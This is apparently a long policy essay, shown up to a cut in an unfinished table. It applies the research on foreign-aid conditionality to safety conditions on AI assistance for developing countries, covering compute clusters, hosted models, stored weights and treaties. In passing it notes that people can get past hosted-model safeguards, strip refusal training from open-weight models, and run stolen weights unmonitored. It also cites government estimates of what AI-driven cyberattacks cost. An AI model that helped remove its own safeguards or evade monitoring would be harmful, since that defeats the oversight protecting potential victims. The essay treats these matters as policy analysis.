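Conditions also fail because of how aid agencies handle their budgets. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, explains that a parliament or head office typically allocates a sum to a country, and staff lower down decide later whether to release it. By then the money usually has no other use, so the agency gains nothing by withholding it, and an unspent balance may lead to a smaller budget the next year. He cites research on Sida, the Swedish aid agency, which found that many country departments paid out as much as 40 per cent of the year's money in the last two months of the budget cycle. Only 2 per cent of the Sida respondents thought that promotion depended on the performance of a person's past projects.

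Svensson (2003) tested this account in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done*, using data from about 200 adjustment programmes. He found no relationship between the share of the promised money that was paid during the reform period and whether the government had carried out the reforms.

Lenders also have old loans to protect, since a government that gets no new money may stop repaying them. Mosley, Noorbakhsh and Paloni, in *The importance of a better design of conditionality for improving implementation*, add that the Bank's major shareholder governments put pressure on it, and that it would lose face by abandoning a country it has publicly backed.

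Donors do sometimes carry out their threat to suspend aid. *Importance of Public Service Reform* (1993) describes how Kenya's government faced more than 150 adjustment conditions and responded with good rhetoric and slow action. In November 1991 frustrated donors suspended all foreign-exchange relief and large blocks of direct aid until they saw substantial progress. But a government facing that many conditions would have had to guess which breaches, and how many, would provoke a suspension.

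Donors go on setting conditions they don't enforce, perhaps because conditions have political support at home. According to *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?* (Barder, 2005), politicians, journalists and other commentators almost all think aid should depend on reform, while people who work in development generally don't, though some accept conditions as "an unfortunate political necessity". Taxpayers in the donor country rarely see what aid achieves abroad, but they can see that it came with conditions. A minister could announce a strict safety condition on an AI project to the same audience and get most of the political benefit that day.

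### Compliance on paper

A government that wants the next instalment but not the reform can make only the changes the donor will see. Gunning recounts that in the last years of Kenneth Kaunda's rule in Zambia, the government agreed with the IMF on a programme to create a market-oriented economy but did not intend to carry it out. It formally abolished price controls and kept enforcing them. This is paper compliance, which means adopting the laws or bodies a condition requires without changing practice.

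Governments can also evade conditions in subtler ways. Mosley and colleagues mention governments that meet the minor conditions and leave the important ones, cancel out a reform with a second measure, or reverse it soon after the review. Lenders can be complicit. When the World Bank has political reasons to lend to a reluctant government, staff may fill the agreement with conditions that are easy to meet or already met. Mosley and colleagues heard a seminar speaker call this "Christmas-lights conditionality".

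The World Bank reported in 1992 that African governments had fully met 73 per cent of the conditions in their adjustment loans between 1980 and 1990, and had met 87 per cent at least substantially. In 1997 the Bank looked instead at whether reforms had taken place in each country over time, and rated about 40 per cent of the countries as very poor compliers. The two reports cover different periods, so some of the gap may be a real decline, but much of it probably comes from the method. A loan-by-loan count still treats a condition as met if the government reverses the reform the following year.

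Lenders got the same response when they asked for ownership itself. Around the turn of the century, they began asking poor countries to write national poverty reduction strategies, which donors would then support. Svensson cites a 2004 World Bank study that concluded countries had put more effort into completing the documents, which gave them access to money, than into improving how they made policy.

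Donors are often badly placed to notice any of this. Svensson describes a grant for primary schools in Uganda, funded largely by aid and monitored by the World Bank. The central ministries' accounts showed money going out regularly, but a survey of 250 schools found that on average only 13 per cent of the grant reached them between 1991 and 1995, and that most schools received nothing. Local officials and politicians had taken the rest. A donor relying on those accounts would also have missed a government pretending to comply, though the central government wasn't doing so in this case.

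### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how these mechanisms interact. The numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

Suppose a donor offers aid worth *A* to a government on the condition that it carry out a reform, which would cost the government *c*. The government gains *b* from the reform itself. It can instead comply only on paper, at a cost of *k*. The donor detects this with probability *p* and, if it does, withholds the aid with probability *q*.

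Real compliance is worth *A* + *b* − *c* to the government. Paper compliance is worth *A* − *k* − *pqA*, where *pqA* is the aid it should expect to lose. The government therefore does better by really complying when

*pqA* ≥ *c* − *b* − *k*.

Let *A* be 100, *c* 30, *k* 5, *p* 0.5 and *q* 0.3. The expected loss from cheating is then 15. A government that sees no value in the reform (*b* = 0) saves 25 by cheating, which is more than the expected loss, so it cheats. It signs because it expects to end up with 80, compared with 70 if it complied and nothing if it refused the aid. If the government values the reform at 15, cheating saves it only 10, which is less than the expected loss, so it complies.

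Ownership, in the sense of officials' own commitment to a policy, enters through *b*. The donor can try to change the other quantities.

| Case | Expected loss from cheating | Saving from cheating | Does the government comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, *b* = 0 | 15 | 25 | No |
| Government values the reform at 15 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| *b* = 0, but donor detects nine cheats in ten | 27 | 25 | Yes, narrowly |
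| *b* = 0, but donor withholds aid whenever it detects cheating | 50 | 25 | Yes |
| *b* = 0, but donor directly pays 20 of the cost | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| *b* = 15, but donor has already delivered half the aid | 7.5 | 10 | No |

With the starting values, a condition changes what the government does only when *b* is at least 10 and less than 30. Below 10, the government takes the money and cheats. At 30 or above, it would reform without any aid, so the condition achieves nothing, although it looks like a success. This is perhaps why people who study conditionality disagree so much, since they can all be right about some governments.

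The more a condition is justified by protecting people in other countries, the less of its benefit goes to the government that has to comply, so *b* tends to be small. Governments therefore often have the most reason to comply only on paper with the conditions that are easiest to defend against a charge of paternalism. Paying for compliance directly, for instance by funding the guards and locks for a computing cluster, looks more promising than making a threat nobody believes.

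The model leaves out a lot, including divisions within a government, where the ministry that signs an agreement may not be the one that bears the consequences. Its probabilities are also the government's guesses about what the donor will do, based partly on what happened to other countries.

### The test by Dollar and Svensson

The best-known statistical test of conditional lending is *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson 2000), the published version of the 1998 draft. Dollar and Svensson asked whether the borrower's politics or the World Bank's efforts better explained which reforms succeeded. They wrote the draft at the Bank, so they had little motive to play down its influence.

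They measured success by the ratings of the Bank's Operations Evaluation Department, which reports to the Bank's Board and is independent of its managers. Evaluators visited each country after the loan had closed and judged whether the government had achieved the larger purpose of the reform, such as freer trade, whether or not it had met each condition. The ratings are subjective, but they track some measurable economic outcomes. Successful ratings were associated with a fall in inflation of almost 33 percentage points by three years after closing, and with a budget balance better by 3.5 per cent of national output.

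People who cite Dollar and Svensson's study give different numbers of loans, all of them correct. Dollar and Svensson started with 272 adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995. They had data on the borrower's politics for 220 of these, and nearly all the data they needed for 182, of which 65 (36 per cent) had failed. Their final statistical test used 179, presumably because three loans lacked one of the extra variables it required. In the 1998 draft they gave the main sample as 179 in one place and 182 in another, while in the article they gave 182 for the main sample and 179 only for the final test.

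The averages for the 182 loans already suggest the answer:

| | 117 successful loans | 65 failed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Government that had come to power by election | 50.4% | 32.3% |
| Average number of government crises during the programme | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff weeks spent on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent on supervision | 69 | 101 |

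Successful and failed loans had almost the same number of conditions, but failed loans received about 50 per cent more supervision. This is probably because staff spend extra time on loans that are already in trouble, so the difference does not show that supervision causes reforms to fail.

Dollar and Svensson corrected for this in two stages. They first predicted how much staff time each loan would get, using facts that they argued influence staffing but not the success of a reform, such as the region, the country's population and the size of the loan. They then checked whether this predicted time, rather than the actual time, correlated with success. A crisis halfway through the programme can't change the predicted time, so this largely removes the sickest-patient problem. With this correction, the relationship between staff time and success also largely disappeared, and neither preparation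 nor supervision had a detectable effect.

Political factors predicted the results better. The researchers could correctly sort 75 per cent of the loans into successes and failures using the borrower's ethnic divisions, its political stability, its leader's years in power and whether that leader had been elected. That is only a modest improvement on predicting success every time, which would have been right for about 64 per cent of the loans. But the chance of success differed widely between governments. With other factors at their averages, a recently elected government that launched a reform had about a 95 per cent chance of success, compared with about 65 per cent for an unelected leader who had been in power for 13 years.

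The Bank rarely withheld money when reforms failed. It approved four adjustment loans to Zambia in the 1980s, worth $212 million in total, and cancelled less than 2 per cent of it. Its evaluators later judged that three of the four had failed. Dollar and Svensson think Zambia's politics at the time made this largely predictable, and concluded that the role of donors is "to identify reformers not to create them".

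### What the study leaves open

Every loan in the data came with money and conditions, so the study can't show how the same reforms would have fared without them. Jeffrey Sachs had argued that financial aid kept major reforms going by sustaining political support for them. Dollar and Svensson cite his claim but concede that they can't test it, because virtually every modern reform programme received aid. As Gunning points out, their variables measure the efforts of the Bank's staff, including efforts to pressure a government, and don't show whether aid itself can buy a change of policy.

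Easterly (2004) came closer to that question by estimating the effect of repeated adjustment lending on countries' policies and growth. He found no positive effect on either. He used an instrumental variables regression, a method related to the one Dollar and Svensson used for staff time. It depends on finding a variable that influences lending but doesn't otherwise influence the outcome, and critics can nearly always dispute the choice of variable.

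Case studies support the same conclusion. Devarajan, Dollar and Holmgren, in *Aid and Reform in Africa*, classed Ghana and Uganda as successful reformers and Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo as non-reformers. Gunning notes that all the countries they studied received large amounts of aid for reform, but by his count only Ghana, Uganda and Mali reformed successfully. In several others, including Kenya and Tanzania, aid seems to have postponed reform. Case studies have their own bias, because donors like to exaggerate their influence and recipient governments like to deny it.

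The famous result about the number of conditions also rests on weaker evidence than the result about staff time. Dollar and Svensson tested the number of conditions only in a simpler regression on 163 loans, and dropped it when they found no relationship with success. They didn't correct for the possibility that reluctant governments get longer lists. If they do, the regression could have missed that extra conditions helped somewhat. Even for staff time, the two-stage correction made the margins of error roughly three times as wide, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that a lender can rescue a bad loan by adding conditions and supervisors, but it is much weaker evidence that conditions never matter.

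### Whether better design helps

Mosley and colleagues object to Dollar and Svensson's measure of success. According to the article's own appendix, the evaluators' rating also reflected whether the reform's design was suitable for reducing poverty and encouraging private business. A government could therefore keep all its promises and still have its reform rated a failure because the Bank had given it a poor plan, so the rating can't cleanly distinguish unwilling borrowers from badly designed loans. Mosley and colleagues add that it is strange to judge reforms of the 1980s by their effect on poverty, because reducing poverty became an explicit aim of adjustment programmes only in the 1990s.

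Their own test used the Bank's 1997 ratings of each African country's compliance across all its programmes. They found that compliance depended on the country's income level, its economic position at the start, its economic performance and political stability during the programme, conditions in the world economy, and the amount of money behind the programme. A lender controls the amount of money and can plan for some of the other factors, for example by asking for less when export prices collapse. They concluded that poor policy design and weak institutions were partly to blame for poor compliance.

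This challenge is reasonable but not decisive. The test has only 35 data points, all from sub-Saharan Africa, and the researchers advise caution. They had no usable data on ownership or supervision. They also confirmed one of Dollar and Svensson's main findings, that political stability matters. On balance, domestic politics seems to limit what is possible, while a programme's size and timing may decide some borderline cases.

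In their 1998 draft, Dollar and Svensson report that an earlier study by Mosley, Harrigan and Toye concluded that the Bank's conditional aid had changed policies "a little, but not as much as the Bank hoped". That study and a review by the Bank both found that conditions were more effective when they covered a small range of things that could be counted. Kenya's 150 conditions were far from a small range.

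All this evidence comes from loans of the 1980s and 1990s. The World Bank now relies more on prior actions, which are reforms a government must complete before it is paid, so staff no longer face the same temptation to pay for a reform that hasn't happened. But once the Bank has paid, it has little left to withhold. A government can pass the required law, receive the money and then quietly stop enforcing the law.

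### Conditions that a willing government can use

Dollar and Svensson thought the best justification for conditional lending was that it could help sincere reformers. Suppose a finance minister wants to cut tariffs but expects a later cabinet to give in to the protected industries. By signing an agreement with a lender, she makes it harder for her successors to reverse the cuts. Membership of the World Trade Organization can have a similar effect. An agreement may also reassure investors who have no other reason to believe a government is now committed to reform. Gunning thought this especially useful in Africa, where many reforms were recent and investors were slow to revise their view of the risks. But a third of programmes fail and the money usually arrives anyway, so investors learn little when a country signs one.

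Conditions can in theory help both sides even when the government is less public-spirited. Gunning describes a model by Adam and O'Connell in which a government serves only a small favoured group. It would spend unconditional aid on payments to that group, so a sensible donor gives it nothing. If the donor can make aid conditional on lower taxes on investment, the donor will give, the economy grows faster, and the government is better off than with no aid. However, the government in this model decides once and can't go back on its decision, so the model leaves out the main problem in practice, which is that governments go back on what they agreed.

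Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, accepted that conditions can't secure lasting reform from an unwilling government, but argued that aid had still influenced policy choices for the better. Vietnam may be an example. According to research that Gunning cites, donors there contributed a lot to the policy debate but had almost no power to force through a reform that the authorities opposed.

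Reforms with strong domestic support can survive considerable pressure. *Conditionality and the Political Economy of Policy Reform in Latin America* recounts that none of the major Latin American countries introduced currency controls after the Mexican peso crisis of December 1994. Mexico, Brazil and Peru continued privatising, and Argentina's government used the crisis to pass labour and pension reforms that had been stuck in Congress. A government that had liberalised only to please its lenders could have used the crisis as an excuse to reverse its reforms. Several of these countries had their own reasons to keep them, having been through hyperinflation in the 1980s.

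Many donors responded to this research by trying to choose governments that already wanted to reform. But Svensson points out that few of the poorest countries have the institutions donors look for. Selection is also weaker when a condition is meant to protect outsiders. A lender that finances only willing reformers loses little if other governments keep their tariffs. A donor that gives AI assistance only to careful governments will see good compliance, but it does nothing about a careless government that can get the same equipment elsewhere.

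To make the threat to withhold aid believable, Svensson proposed that a donor commit one sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performed, instead of promising each country a fixed amount. Money withheld from one government would then go to another, so staff would no longer gain by paying regardless of performance. He acknowledged that recipients might collude and that managers in aid agencies might resist losing their discretion. Such competition would also be hard to reconcile with the promise of predictable aid that donors made in Paris.

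Uganda's school grants improved by a different route. After the survey became public, the central government began advertising in newspapers how much money it had sent for schools and when, so that head teachers and parents could complain if it didn't arrive. By 2001 schools were receiving 80 per cent of their entitlement on average, and Svensson credits the campaign with a significant part of the improvement. Detection rose because the people checking wanted the money themselves and were at the schools where it was due. Probably no one has the same motive and access to check a log of computing jobs in a guarded building.

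## Which AI assistance could raise catastrophic risk

Imposed conditions often fail, so a donor has good reason to keep its list of conditions short. A safety condition is worth including only if the assistance would add a serious risk. The added risk depends on what someone could do with the donor's help that they couldn't do, or couldn't do as soon, without it.

Dennis and colleagues are concerned mainly about misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and about competition. More resources could bring more developers to the frontier, where companies afraid of losing a race may skimp on safety tests. But sharing could also reduce competition, because a country that expects to benefit anyway loses less by staying out of the race. Ordinary aid would bring few low-income countries near the frontier, so misuse is the more plausible concern for most of them.

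### Skills, connections and data

Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite. They recommend that countries with frontier AI companies fund basic digital infrastructure immediately because it has clear benefits and few risks. A machine learning course could in principle help a future attacker, but so could a chemistry degree, and no donor could identify the dangerous student in advance. Going online makes a hospital easier to attack, which is a reason to pay for its security, but most of the harm from a single badly protected hospital would fall on its own patients.

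Most data likewise does not raise catastrophic risk. Crop records, clinic statistics and text in neglected languages help local developers build useful products. The exceptions are a few kinds of scientific data, such as some data on dangerous pathogens, which could make a model more useful to someone planning an attack. Detailed methods for training frontier models would also carry some risk, because they let anyone get more out of the same chips. But companies guard these methods for commercial reasons and are unlikely to share them. A donor that worries about such material should restrict it at home too, since anything published in one country is soon available everywhere.

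Money is only as risky as what the recipient buys with it.

### Access to a hosted model

When a company runs a model on its own servers, people elsewhere can send it requests but can't copy it. The danger is that someone gets past the safeguards and uses the model to help with an attack. The provider can watch for this, block requests, ban users and, if necessary, withdraw the model.

Aid adds little to catastrophic risk, because the best-known models are already on sale in most countries. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month of moderate use of one leading model in early 2025 cost about 18 dollars, or roughly 17 per cent of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. That price keeps out students and small businesses, but it would hardly stop a group with the money and skill to attempt a catastrophic attack.

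The risk is higher if the donor arranges something that ordinary customers can't buy. A security agency might want a version that refuses fewer requests, so that it can test its defences. A health ministry might reasonably insist that a foreign company not read its patients' records, and the provider might then switch off the monitoring that would have caught misuse. If the donor arranges only what ordinary customers can buy, the provider's usual terms of service already cover the risk. Models built for a single purpose, such as reading chest X-rays, raise even fewer concerns.

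### A computing cluster

Suppose the minister's cluster has 1,000 H100 chips, a widely used type made by the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for each chip in a number format common in AI training. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet, this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the calculations, and the speed is halved without it. Large training runs generally don't use sparsity, so the realistic maximum is about 990 trillion operations per second per chip.

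Real training runs also fall well short of the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, a year's work comes to

1,000 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This assumes the cluster runs day and night on a single job. A cluster shared between hospitals and universities would do much less, especially where the power often fails.

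Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated how many operations went into training various models. It also scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. Dividing its training estimates by the cluster's annual output shows how long the cluster would need:

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Time on the cluster | ECI score |
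|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 20 months | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 40 years | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 years | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Under 6 months | 148 |

Epoch AI labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. It gives none for closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so these figures don't show how far the cluster is from the current frontier.

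The last row is less reassuring than the comparison with Grok 4, which would take a university an impractical 40 years to train. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored far above GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of the estimated computation, and about as high as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth. Better training methods probably explain much of this, though its developers may also have learned from the outputs of stronger models. The estimate presumably leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments, and a new national computing centre wouldn't have Moonshot's engineers. Even so, a cluster that is too small to train a dangerous model with today's methods could be large enough in a few years.

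Someone with a cluster can also adapt an open-weight model, which takes far less computing power and expertise than training one from scratch. Adapting it can include removing its training to refuse harmful requests.

Running models takes computing power as well. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 470 gigabytes, which fits in a server with eight H100s and 640 gigabytes of memory. The minister's cluster could run 125 copies at once, each answering many requests. Someone who took over the cluster could use those copies to attack many targets in parallel. If the cluster's defences were poor, they could do this from another continent.

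A single attempt doesn't need a cluster, though. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the cost of cyberattacks on a simulated company network. At advertised prices, one long attempt cost an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. The cluster adds to the risk mainly through scale. A university server with eight chips would need almost 60 years to train Kimi K2.5 and could run only one copy of Qwen3-235B, so conditions on such a server would achieve almost nothing.

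### Model weights stored in the country

A government may want a model on its own servers so that its data stays in the country and no foreign company can cut off its access. If the model is open-weight, guarding that copy against theft is pointless because anyone can download the model.

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it unmonitored, and the developer can't recall it. The thief and the victims may have no connection to the country the weights were stolen from. Each additional storage site gives thieves another target, including those working for well-equipped foreign intelligence services.

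The danger also depends on how far the model is ahead of open-weight models. An attacker gains little from stealing a model if open-weight models are already as capable.

### Help with testing and regulation

Some assistance lowers catastrophic risk. Funding a national team that tests models, responds to cyberattacks or spots outbreaks early protects the recipient and its neighbours. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the United States sharing data on objects in orbit, even with China, because a satellite collision would harm both countries.

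Donors would gain from such help too. An essay from Brookings, an American research institute, points out that developers test even multilingual models mostly in English, so they could miss dangerous behaviour in other languages. African testers are well placed to find such behaviour. But developers decide who gets access, and Sienka Dounia, an African researcher in AI safety, said he met scepticism when he asked for it.

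Testers may need models with weakened safeguards, and their results could interest an attacker, so those models and results should be handled carefully. But withholding the training itself until a government had adopted safety rules would be perverse, because the government needs trained people to write and apply them.

### What withholding aid would prevent

For most uses of AI, a recipient that is refused help can use an open-weight model instead, so a threat to withhold that help is more effective the further those models lag behind closed ones.

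In May 2026 Epoch AI put open models' average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index. The gap may be larger than four months suggests, since 8 points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the online forum LessWrong, found that the lag is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, as on public ones. It also noted that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often access open models through outside companies that may run them badly.

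Researchers have studied cyber capabilities more closely. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. It also tested them on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On the long attack, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025, the lag behind closed models had been six to ten months.

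AISI doesn't extend this result to other capabilities, and it had few long simulations to compare. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

A gap of a few months between closed and open models can still matter a great deal, because while it lasts, defenders can use the stronger models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen, and warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best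 closed American models. The two institutes reached a similar verdict on a later open model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

On these estimates, refusing hosted access to today's frontier models would delay a determined attacker by perhaps four to seven months. Refusal could also backfire, because the people refused may turn to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Several of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, which a Western donor's conditions do not bind. The delay would be longer if open-weight developers fell behind or stopped publishing their best models.

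Withholding chips is different because they cannot be downloaded. A refusal could keep a government short of computing power for years if no other lender stepped in. But most of the people who lost out would have harmless uses for it. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, in which 1 per cent had specialised chips on site and 4 per cent paid to rent them. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free online tools.

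### When one failure is enough

Suppose a developer lets 20 countries store a closed model's weights, on condition that each guards them properly. Each complies with probability 0.95, which is far better than the record of most aid conditions. If the countries' chances are independent, the probability that all 20 comply is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The chance that at least one site is badly guarded is then 64 per cent, and a thief needs only one. For the developer to be 95 per cent sure that they all comply, each country would need to be about 99.7 per cent likely to comply. With only five sites, the chance of full compliance would rise to 77 per cent, even if each country were no more likely to comply than before.

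The calculation assumes that countries comply independently of one another, which is wrong in several common situations. If all 20 sites use the same security software, a single flaw could expose them all. Failures then tend to happen together, so the chance of full compliance is higher than 36 per cent, rising to 95 per cent if all sites always comply or fail together. An unpunished breach in one country may also lead other governments to relax their compliance.

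The result is worse when compliance varies between countries. If 19 countries each comply with probability 0.99 and one complies with probability 0.19, the average is still 0.95, but the chance that all comply falls to about 16 per cent. Donors are most likely to report the average compliance rate, which would not show that one country is unlikely to comply.

Not every badly guarded site would have its weights stolen. If one in ten did, for illustration, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10 per cent, which is much lower than 64 per cent but still high if the stolen model could help cause a catastrophe.

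For other kinds of assistance, partial compliance is worth more. An attacker who takes control of one of 20 clusters gains only that cluster's computing power. Conditions on clusters are therefore like conditions on climate finance, where each country that cuts its emissions helps a little even if others don't. Hosted access is somewhere in between. The provider can close an abused account and keep serving everyone else, but a single user could do irreversible harm before the provider noticed.

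### Where a condition could be justified

The case for safety conditions is strongest for the weights of closed frontier models. Sharing them adds a large risk to people everywhere, and the developer can keep them if the security isn't good enough. Because one security failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe, it would be safer to store the weights in very few places and offer other countries hosted access than to rely on security promises from 20 countries. The case weakens once open-weight models catch up, so a particular model may need strict security for less than a year.

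A large cluster could justify narrower conditions, such as controlling who enters the building, protecting the system against remote intrusion and knowing who runs the biggest jobs. The size threshold is a matter of judgement and would need regular review as training methods improve. Eight chips are clearly too few, but 1,000 are enough to matter for running and adapting models, though far too few to repeat Grok 4's training run. Even a large cluster is little reason to demand a national law on AI development, since the risk the donor adds is in one building.

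Hosted access needs extra conditions only if the donor arranges weaker safeguards or less monitoring than ordinary customers get. Connectivity, general training, ordinary data, single-purpose tools, and help with testing or regulation add too little risk to justify conditions, and some of them reduce risk.

A donor could still withhold something harmless, such as a fibre-optic cable, until the recipient passed an AI safety law. The donor would then be using the cable as leverage and would have to justify the law on grounds other than danger from the cable.

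## Safety conditions proposed for AI assistance and those in force

Some researchers propose offering countries AI's benefits on the condition that they join a common system of safety rules. Governments, foundations and the UN have begun to finance AI in developing countries, but their terms look quite different from these proposals.

### Access in return for safety commitments

Dennis and colleagues start from a collective action problem. All countries may gain if everyone follows common safety standards, but a single country may gain more by ignoring them while the others comply. A country with a small AI industry may also fear that joining would hold it back. If countries had to join to get access to AI, the benefits of joining could outweigh the drawbacks.

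In such a bargain, the recipient might get computing power, access to models or a share of AI profits. In return, it would join an international safety agreement and follow its protocols. Dennis and colleagues suggest checking compliance through regular audits and reporting duties. If the computing power comes through the cloud, the provider could also classify customers' jobs to check that none of them trains a high-risk model. Future chips might have adjustable controls built in, though Dennis and colleagues caution that this needs much more research. The obvious penalty for a breach is to withdraw access, at least where it comes through the cloud.

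They describe options and leave the detailed terms, including who would judge a breach, to negotiation. The choice of judge matters a great deal because they also describe several ways a powerful country could abuse the bargain. For example, it could impose new trade controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions.

Coercion could also develop slowly. Suppose the minister accepts free access to a foreign model, and over five years her government builds its tax office and clinics around it. The donor could then threaten to cut access unless she adopts an unrelated policy. Dennis and colleagues also worry about contracts that forbid the recipient to develop competing models or require it to use only the provider's cloud. Such commercial terms could easily appear in the same document as a safety condition. Dennis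 and colleagues cite a precedent from climate policy, where restrictive intellectual property clauses made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology received under the Kyoto Protocol.

Donors can break their promises too. A country that has planned around a promised benefit may be worse off if the benefit disappears than if nobody had offered it. Dennis and colleagues therefore want frontier AI states and companies to give credible assurances of their own. Recipients have good reason to ask for them, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

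Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, and recipients would not have to promise anything in return. But the threshold might be as high as a noticeable fraction of the world's output, so the money may never arrive.

### The Oxford framework

The bargain makes safety a condition of access. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, instead includes safety in its definition of benefit sharing, which is fair distribution of and access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework's three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Non-proliferation is a term from nuclear policy for keeping a dangerous technology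 from spreading.

Under this definition, a transfer that spread a dangerous capability wouldn't be successful benefit sharing, even if the recipient wanted it very much. The framework also sets out prerequisites for readiness among "Global Majority" countries, meaning the developing countries where most people live.

The pillars could be linked strongly or weakly. In a strong version, a country that let dangerous capabilities spread would lose its share of AI's profits. In a weak version, the country would keep its share, and safety limits would apply only to transfers that could themselves do harm. The framework's summary fits either version and specifies no inspector or penalty. The weak version is much easier to defend, because a cash transfer adds little risk.

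*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives more concrete examples. It is based on the workshop that contributed to the framework and was written for India's AI summit of February 2026. It proposes that India supply partner countries with computing credits, hosted multilingual models and training for government teams. Countries signing the summit declaration would commit to open-weight models, culturally representative datasets and responsible licences. The post also proposes that developing countries lead a review of the benefits and harms of AI already in use there.

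The proposed duties would apply to everyone who signed the declaration, including the countries that supply the technology, but the post again assigns no inspector and no penalty. It also calls for both open-weight models and safeguards that stop openness from spreading risks. These are hard to combine because prohibiting an attack in a licence doesn't prevent it. The conflict is probably minor for the small, efficient models the workshop wanted for farming and schools, because they are much less capable than frontier models.

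Wiaterek and Snoeij, two contributors to the framework, had already argued in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. If so, recipients might distrust any inspector that either country appointed.

### Certificates, membership and treaties

The most forceful version of the bargain uses trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation, which would certify that states comply with international standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. A certified state would get access to the other members' markets, and one that lost its certificate would presumably lose that access.

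This is a condition on national policy, the most disputed kind. It would require a country to adopt and enforce rules for its whole territory, and to police sales to any neighbours that stayed out. But it might be harder to evade than an ordinary aid condition. A country would stand to lose much more than one project, and the penalty would follow from a rule, so no aid official would have to decide to stop a payment. Member governments would still be tempted to overlook violations, since each would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

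Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties tend to work better if they deal with trade or finance and can be enforced. This is encouraging for the certification proposal, though governments may agree to enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply. If the United States and China both joined, other countries would have a powerful incentive to follow, and a country with no AI industry of its own would have almost no choice.

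Certification would also be limited, because an inspector could confirm that a country had required tests and guarded its computers, but not that the models there were harmless. Britain's AI Security Institute has cautioned, in a statement that Scholefield and colleagues quote, that current tests can't give confident assurance that a system is safe.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) explores a shared body through which countries would develop or obtain advanced AI together. Joining a governance regime might be a precondition for membership, and the body might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Most of the checking would therefore happen before a country received anything. The paper acknowledges that access alone might achieve little, because poor countries also lack the education, infrastructure and local businesses to make use of it. This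 also weakens the condition, because a country that would benefit little from access has little reason to join the regime.

Some treaty proposals include unconditional promises of benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes limiting how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Each member state would report evidence of dangerous AI development or suspected breaches, and protect whistleblowers. Under Article VII, members would also commit to collaborating "in good-faith" on measures to distribute AI's benefits globally.

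Article VII doesn't tie a country's share to its compliance, and "globally" seems to include countries that never sign. This avoids the charge of coercion but gives a reluctant country no extra reason to join. The promises are also uneven, since a developing country would accept a precise numerical limit on training, while richer members would accept a duty to cooperate that specifies no sum, deadline or formula.

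How much such a limit would restrict a recipient depends on the number. Scholefield and colleagues list the training thresholds in several proposals. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, the minister's cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would reach them in the times below:

| Proposal | Threshold in training operations | What happens above it | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
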